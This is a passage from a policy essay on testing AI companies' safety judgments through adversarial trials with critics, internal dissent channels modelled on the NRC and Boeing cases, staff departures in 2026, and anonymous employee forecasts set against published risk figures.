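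A computer assigns 400 volunteers at random to two groups of 200, one with the model and one without. Both sides expect about 10% of the group without the model to complete the task. The company expects 12% of the group with the model to complete it, and the critics expect 30%. Before the trial, the company and the critics sign an agreement on what each result would mean.

| Lead of the group with the model | What the company accepts | What the critics accept |
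|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points or less | It can keep its claim about this model | They withdraw their claim about this model |
| Between 5 and 15 points | The trial is inconclusive | The trial is inconclusive |
| 15 points or more | It withdraws its claim and delays release until it has stronger safeguards | They can keep their claim |

A trial of this size would favor the company about 85% of the time if the company's prediction is right, and the critics about 90% of the time if theirs is. It would almost never favor the wrong side, whereas a trial with only 20 people in each group would do so about one time in seven. If the result is inconclusive, each side could propose one more study, as Kahneman and Hertwig did.

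The sides would probably argue most about the task. Critics might say that it leaves out the stage where a model helps most. The company might say that a real weapon requires many further steps, so finishing one task proves little. The arbiter should ask each side to list every reason it might later give for dismissing an unwelcome result. The sides can then fix each problem or agree in writing to accept the result despite it.

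The company should also give the arbiter the results of any similar trial it has already run. Otherwise it could agree only to tests it knew it would pass.

A university or government laboratory that neither side has funded could act as arbiter. Each side could strike names from a list until they reached one both accepted. The analysts shouldn't know which group had the model until they have finished. One arbiter in the survey by Isch and colleagues took this precaution. When a theory's main supporters won't take part, Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting people who work with them. A company could send a biologist with no role in the launch, although the executives who decide on the release would still have to sign the agreement.

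The joint report would give the predictions, the success rates and the verdict. It would leave out the model's answers and anything else that might help an attacker.

The company might have a newer model by the time a trial like this ends. A reassuring result would not carry over to a more capable successor, though an alarming one probably would. The company could start with an early version and agree with its critics beforehand on how much the model can improve before the result no longer applies.

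The same method would work for a decision to restrict a model. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, it could have asked a skeptic such as Heidy Khlaaf to predict how many more serious software flaws security researchers would find with that model than with one already on sale.

### Refusals and second thoughts

A company that refuses to take part may be afraid of losing, but it may also have good reasons, such as not wanting outsiders to see a model before launch or thinking the proposed test is a bad one. A written biology quiz, for instance, would reveal little about whether a novice could do the laboratory work. Collaborators can end up with a poor test even when everyone is honest. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a report from another collaboration on consciousness, warns that looking for a test on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to a test that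 is peripheral to some of the theories.

Suppose 30% of companies whose judgment tracks the evidence would refuse a critic's first proposal, compared with 60% of companies whose judgment tracks their incentives. If a company refuses, an observer who began with even odds should put the chance that it tracks the evidence at 33%. Now suppose the arbiter has promised confidentiality and invited the company to propose a test of its own. If only 5% of companies that track the evidence would still refuse, compared with 40% of those that track their incentives, an observer who began with even odds should put the chance at 11% after a refusal. It is therefore worth removing legitimate reasons for refusing before drawing conclusions from a refusal.

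A company that accepts the trial and then reinterprets the result is easier to assess, because the arbiter has the company's list of objections. If the company had already recorded its doubts about the task, it is being consistent. A new objection may still be correct, since Kahneman and Hertwig learned something neither had foreseen. The arbiter could describe the alleged flaw to independent experts who haven't seen the result and ask how serious it is. If they consider it minor, the company probably considers it serious because of what the trial showed.

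Critics should meet the same standard. If a group won't name any result that would reassure it, outsiders have a reason to discount its warnings.

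## Dissent channels and anonymous forecasts inside the company

An adversarial collaboration brings in outside critics, but the people who know most about the weak points of a risk judgment often work for the company, and some of them ran the tests. A dissent channel lets them object formally without being punished. An anonymous forecast is easier for them, because they only have to give a number.

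Dissent differs from whistleblowing, which means reporting wrongdoing, often to a regulator or a journalist. A dissenter may think everyone followed the rules and still got the answer wrong. Motivated reasoning usually breaks no rule, so staff who suspect it may have nothing to report to a whistleblowing hotline. Dissent also differs from playing devil's advocate, where a manager appoints someone to argue against a plan regardless of what that person believes.

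### Real and appointed dissenters

Appointing a devil's advocate seems to work less well than real disagreement, though it is attractive because nobody has to risk a career. An article in Spirituality & Health, *how to make the best decisions* (2018), describes an experiment in which people considered how much compensation to award in a case. Each participant learned that two others shared her preference for a low award, while a third wanted a high one. Some participants believed the third person really held this view, and others believed the experimenter had asked for it. The arguments were scripted and the same in both cases.

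In an earlier comparison of real dissenters and devil's advocates, a devil's advocate mostly prompted people to think of more support for the view they already held. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) then measured the number and quality of solutions people produced when they heard a real dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to agree with it. The real dissenter did better than all three. So even an advocate who believed the argument had less effect when people knew she was playing a part.

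In a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Charlan Nemeth says that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending to disagree. She adds that a single challenger frees others to think for themselves, even when the challenger is wrong.

These were laboratory exercises in which nobody's job or stock depended on the result. An appointed critic can also be very useful when a fault is obvious once found. The group that checked the space shuttle's software had orders to be adversarial, and it kept its standards up. Real dissent probably matters more for judgment calls, such as whether five worried researchers out of 16 is a lot. A company can't order anyone to disagree sincerely, but it can avoid punishing those who do.

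### Why staff keep quiet

Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, argue that powerful forces in many organizations lead employees to withhold what they know about problems. Managers dislike negative feedback, and some assume that they know best or that disagreement is unhealthy. As employees talk to one another, they come to believe that speaking up is dangerous and changes nothing.

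*Organizational silence* is a theoretical paper, but some evidence suggests that silence is common. According to NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, a survey of 845 line managers found that only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged people to express opinions openly. In Morrison and Milliken's interviews with working MBA students, 85% had at some point felt unable to raise a concern. These figures cover every kind of workplace grievance, so they don't measure how often people hide doubts about safety.

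Protection from reprisal helps employees who are afraid to object, but not those who think management has already decided. The second group needs to see an objection change something, or at least receive a serious answer.

### The nuclear regulator's procedure

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has one of the most fully documented dissent channels. Its staff can object to a draft through a "non-concurrence" process. Once the agency has settled its position, they can file a differing professional opinion. The NRC (2023) set out the steps in a directive:

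1. The employee raises the disagreement informally, normally with a supervisor.
2. If that fails, she files a written statement of the agency's position, her own view, and what could happen if the agency ignores it. She can suggest people for the review panel. If she wants confidentiality, a manager can file on her behalf.
3. A program manager screens the statement and helps to set up a panel, normally of three people, including one from her list. Panelists should have no authority over her and, where possible, no part in forming the disputed position.
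4. The panel agrees with her on a summary of the dispute, investigates it and writes a report.
5. A senior manager reads the report, makes a decision and explains it to her in writing.
6. If she is dissatisfied, she can appeal to the agency's top staff official or, for some offices, to the commissioners.

The dissenter must carry out the decision even if she disagrees with it, but she keeps her separate right to go to the inspector general or Congress. The directive also tells the panel to disregard her qualifications and possible motives. That is a good rule for AI companies too, because an argument about the evidence can easily turn into one about who has the worse motives.

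Step 5 is the weak point because the panel's advice isn't binding and the manager who decides is normally the head of the office that produced the disputed document. A dissenter at an AI company would be in a similar position if the executive in charge of a launch ruled on objections to it.

NRC staff rarely use the agency's procedure for filing differing opinions. The NRC (2014) counted 28 filings since 2004 and had decided 24 of them, but it didn't report how often the dissenters won. In an agency-wide survey, 15% of employees said they would be unwilling to file a differing opinion, 18% worried that filing could harm their careers, and 46% were unsure whether it would.

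People who had filed were much more positive. The agency surveyed the 12 who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said management had heard their views, seven said the process had improved the final decision, and six had received an award. But the agency didn't ask those who had left, and they may have been the least satisfied.

A survey reported in Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) had much worse results. Three quarters of participants said they had received poor performance reviews after objecting, 63% felt excluded from work activities, and only 32% thought the agency had fully considered their views. The inspector general substantiated several of the complaints about reviews. This survey probably covered people who had objected to drafts, so it doesn't directly contradict the other survey.

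An internal NRC study, released in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), concluded that fear of reprisal may silence staff, though the data didn't conclusively show that reprisal was widespread. It treated perceived reprisal as seriously as actual reprisal, because a story about a ruined career can silence colleagues whether or not it is true. David Lochbaum, who had requested the study, was harsher in his post on the Union of Concerned Scientists' blog, *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018). The agency had blacked out the statistics from a survey of dissenters because there were so few that readers might have identified individuals, and an AI company's safety team would have the same difficulty.

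The procedure was also slow. The agency aimed to settle a differing opinion within 135 business days, more than six months, and sometimes missed that target. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the agency cut the target to between 11 and 21 business days, depending on how much the issue matters for safety. Staff who review an objection now work on nothing else until they finish. In two trials on draft decisions, the agency took an average of 7.5 business days.

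An AI company would need something like the shorter timetable, because an answer six months after a launch is of little use. But the new system relies on an early ranking of how much each objection matters, which is itself a risk judgment. Congress and the White House had pressed the agency to work faster, so its managers have a reason to rank objections low. An outsider could check a random sample of the rankings.

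### Boeing's authorized representatives

Safety staff at an AI company assess their own employer's product, while the NRC's employees regulate reactors run by others. The safety staff are more like the Boeing employees who certify aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA delegates much of this work to the manufacturer, so these employees are accountable to the FAA for their findings but are paid by Boeing.

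In November 2016, while the 737 MAX was being certified, Boeing surveyed employees. Of those who responded, 39% perceived potential undue pressure and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it, according to the House Transportation Committee's 2020 *Final Committee Report* on the aircraft. A whistleblower gave the survey to the committee.

Two 737 MAX aircraft later crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. The survey shows that Boeing had a warning about its approval process before either crash. It doesn't show that pressure on these employees caused the faults, and some employees may have described ordinary deadlines as undue pressure. After both crashes, the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation in June 2019 and March 2020 over potential undue pressure (Claims Journal, 2020).

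An AI company could ask everyone who works on its risk reports Boeing's two questions. It would learn more if an outside evaluator ran the survey and published the results every year, since people could then see them without a whistleblower.

### Dismissals and departures in 2026

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides. OpenAI alleged a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating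 with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Any company with valuable secrets needs rules about sharing them, and safety researchers can break those rules. To judge whether OpenAI applied its rules fairly, an investigator could look for employees who shared similar material with outsiders in ways that helped the company. OpenAI's account of the dismissals would look weak if it had only reminded those employees of the rules, and much stronger if it had dismissed them too. Either way, the dismissals could have the chilling effect that the NRC's study warned about.

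Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports his resignation alongside the views of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger personally put the risk of extinction above 10% within a decade but considered current models low-risk. He and Coxon may have disagreed less about the danger than about whether Anthropic was handling it responsibly.

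David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026). Robinson's criticism is worth investigating because few people can have seen more of how the company's test results became published conclusions. But "broken" is a broad complaint, and outsiders would learn more from one example of a sentence that changed between draft and publication, including who changed it.

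In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 8, 2026), Yoshua Bengio argues that people who leave can speak more freely and stop lending their skills and reputations to a race they think reckless. But if many safety-minded employees follow this advice, the remaining staff will look more united because the dissenters have left, and fewer people will be there to file objections or tell embedded evaluators where to look. Bengio could be right that the world is safer if they go, but agreement inside the companies would still become less informative.

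### What company policy and the law protect

In the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff a way to anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer. It also promised to protect them from retaliation, to route complaints about that officer to the board, and not to use non-disparagement agreements that would stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

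Anthropic's reporting channel is for broken rules, so an employee who thinks the company followed its policy exactly and still rated a model too favorably has no breach to report. The officer who receives the reports also helps decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic's practice of having colleagues criticize a draft risk report is closer to a dissent channel. If Nemeth is right, this practice will work better when the critics have real doubts than when a manager has assigned them to find fault.

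Since January 2026, California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has protected AI company employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible person inside the company that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief their directors on the reports every quarter.

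Those duties address both beliefs that keep people silent. But a researcher who thinks a risk is moderate when the company has called it low may not be able to point to a specific and substantial danger. An engineer who notices a problem outside her own job isn't covered by these provisions, though more general whistleblower laws may help her. Outside evaluators like METR also aren't on the list of people to whom an employee can safely report.

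### Prediction markets at three companies

Many people who would never file an objection might still give an honest forecast if nobody could trace it to them. Some companies have collected such forecasts through prediction markets, in which employees trade contracts on future events. A contract might pay one token if a project finishes on time and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract trades at 0.7 tokens, the traders collectively estimate about a 70% chance that the project will finish on time.

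In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied markets at Google, Ford and a third firm that makes basic materials. A working-paper version, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), describes how the markets worked. Google let all its employees trade, and 1,465 did between 2005 and 2007. Many contracts concerned the company's quarterly goals, such as launching a product by a certain date. Employees traded in an artificial currency, which they could exchange for raffle tickets for prizes worth $10,000 a quarter. Ford invited only staff with relevant expertise, who forecast weekly car sales and which new features customers would like. The third firm picked 58 employees, of whom 57 took part, and asked mostly about outside events such as commodity prices.

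The forecasts were good on the whole. At Ford, the market's average squared error was 25% lower than the company sales expert's, though with so few forecasts this could have been luck (p = 0.104).

Google's employees were too optimistic, however. After adjusting for other biases, Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that contracts on the best outcome for the company cost about 10 percentage points more than they turned out to be worth. For contracts on whether projects would finish on time, the gap was 24 points. Google's employees showed no such optimism about outside news, and employees at the third firm, where most contracts were about outside events, showed almost none. The optimism seems to have been strongest when employees were predicting their own company's work, which is also what a safety team does when it predicts whether its safeguards will hold.

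Members of a project's team and their friends made the more optimistic trades. Some may have been trying to impress management, but that doesn't explain why the prices of contracts on good outcomes rose by 3 to 4 points soon after a 2% rise in Google's share price. The effect faded within days, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz attribute it to mood. If they are right, a company with a volatile share price should collect its risk forecasts over several weeks.

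The optimism in Google's markets had more or less disappeared by the end of the period. Experienced and successful traders bet against it and made money, while unsuccessful ones tended to drop out. In one of Ford's markets, traders badly overestimated the appeal of features that their colleagues were lukewarm about. That market had less time to improve because the company changed the format after two weeks.

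When Google's traders correctly bet that the company would keep failing to hire a certain senior executive, a manager joked about the "lack of brown-nosing" and then changed the search. The company filled the post that quarter. Executives didn't always welcome such forecasts. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four other companies where senior management shut down or limited a market after it forecast trouble for a project, and one of those projects became a well-known debacle.

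Managers can have respectable reasons for closing an internal prediction market or keeping some questions off it. A market can create inside information that employees might use to trade the company's shares, and Google avoided questions about its advertising revenue for that reason. Anthropic would have to consider this risk now that its shares are listed. Still, investigators should look for cases where a market was closed just after its forecasts turned unfavorable.

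### Comparing private forecasts with the published judgment

These markets weren't fully anonymous, since Google and the third firm publicized their best traders. On a question about safety, even a good reputation as a forecaster could identify someone as a pessimist. Anthropic could go back to the five researchers who gave inconvenient answers about Claude Opus 4.6 only because it knew who they were. An outside evaluator should therefore run the system, withhold the names from the company and never publish results for a very small team.

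The questions can't be about catastrophe itself, which is too rare to score and would leave nobody to collect the prize. They should concern events that the risk judgment makes more or less likely and that will be settled within a year:

- Will an outside group defeat the model's biological safeguards within six months of release?
- Will the company discover that a safeguard described in its risk report wasn't running?
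- Will its next report give this model a higher risk rating?

The company would state its official probability for each event when it publishes its risk report. Staff would give theirs beforehand, without seeing the official figures. The evaluator would then publish the staff's median and spread next to the company's number.

Suppose the company gives 20 unwelcome events a 10% chance each, while the median employee gives each of them 30%. A year later, six have happened. If the events are independent, that result is about 22 times as likely if the staff's figures were right as if the company's were. The company was too optimistic, but it may have been honestly mistaken. To test for a bias towards the profitable answer, the evaluator should include questions where a high estimate of danger benefits the company, such as how many serious flaws customers will find using a model that it is restricting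 as too dangerous. If the company underestimates danger when it wants to sell a model and overestimates it when it wants to restrict one, its errors probably come at least partly from that bias.

A gap between executives' and employees' forecasts can have an innocent cause, such as a new safeguard that most staff haven't heard of. Executives could explain this to the evaluator before anyone knows the outcomes. Agreement isn't very reassuring either, because employees who own stock may share the executives' hopes. Google's employees were free to bet against their managers and were still too optimistic at first. The evaluator could put the same questions to informed outsiders, and should keep asking staff long enough for the better forecasters to emerge.

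Employees might also exaggerate a risk to put pressure on management, or play it down to protect a launch. Paying forecasters for accuracy discourages both. The evaluator would have to exclude anyone who could profit by causing the failure being forecast, such as an engineer who could switch off a safeguard.

### Silence, fear and departure

The Challenger engineers' silence when a NASA manager asked for objections didn't mean they agreed, and an unused dissent channel may be equally misleading. Suppose 20 employees privately think a release is unsafe. If each has a 50% chance of filing an objection, at least one almost certainly will. If fear reduces that chance to 2%, there is a 67% chance that nobody will (0.98²⁰).

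A count of objections therefore means little by itself. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), a review for the NRC, concluded that filings can rise or fall for good or bad reasons, so they don't measure whether a channel works. Forecasts and staff departures help separate the possible explanations.

| Why nobody objects | Anonymous forecasts | Departures |
|---|---|---|
| Staff agree with the company | Close to the official figures | Unrelated to opinions on risk |
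| Staff are afraid | More worried than the official figures | May rise later |
| Dissenters have left | Once more worried, now close to the official figures | Concentrated among worried staff |

This month's forecasts can look the same whether employees agree or the dissenters have left, so the evaluator also needs last year's forecasts. The evaluator could also let people file objections for some months after they leave. Former NRC employees could have told the agency things that the nine who answered its survey could not.

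Dissenters can be wrong, and they can have personal motives. A researcher may resent missing a promotion, or may be about to join a rival or start an evaluation company. Leaving Anthropic two months before its listing may have cost Coxon a lot of money, although departing employees usually keep their vested stock. Such a sacrifice is evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can still misjudge risks.

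Not every channel should be expected to overturn many decisions. Colleagues settle most disagreements informally, so the cases that reach a formal panel are often those in which managers have already heard the argument and rejected it. Officials interviewed for Harrison's review thought the NRC should keep its procedure even if it never changed a decision, because staff deserve a serious answer. But for an outsider trying to detect motivated reasoning, a channel that never changes anything is a bad sign, especially if later events often prove the dissenters right. The company should publish how many objections it received, how many it accepted, and whether the rejected ones turned out to be right. It should also record which objections opposed a release and which opposed a restriction, since a company that follows the evidence should sometimes accept objections that cost it money.
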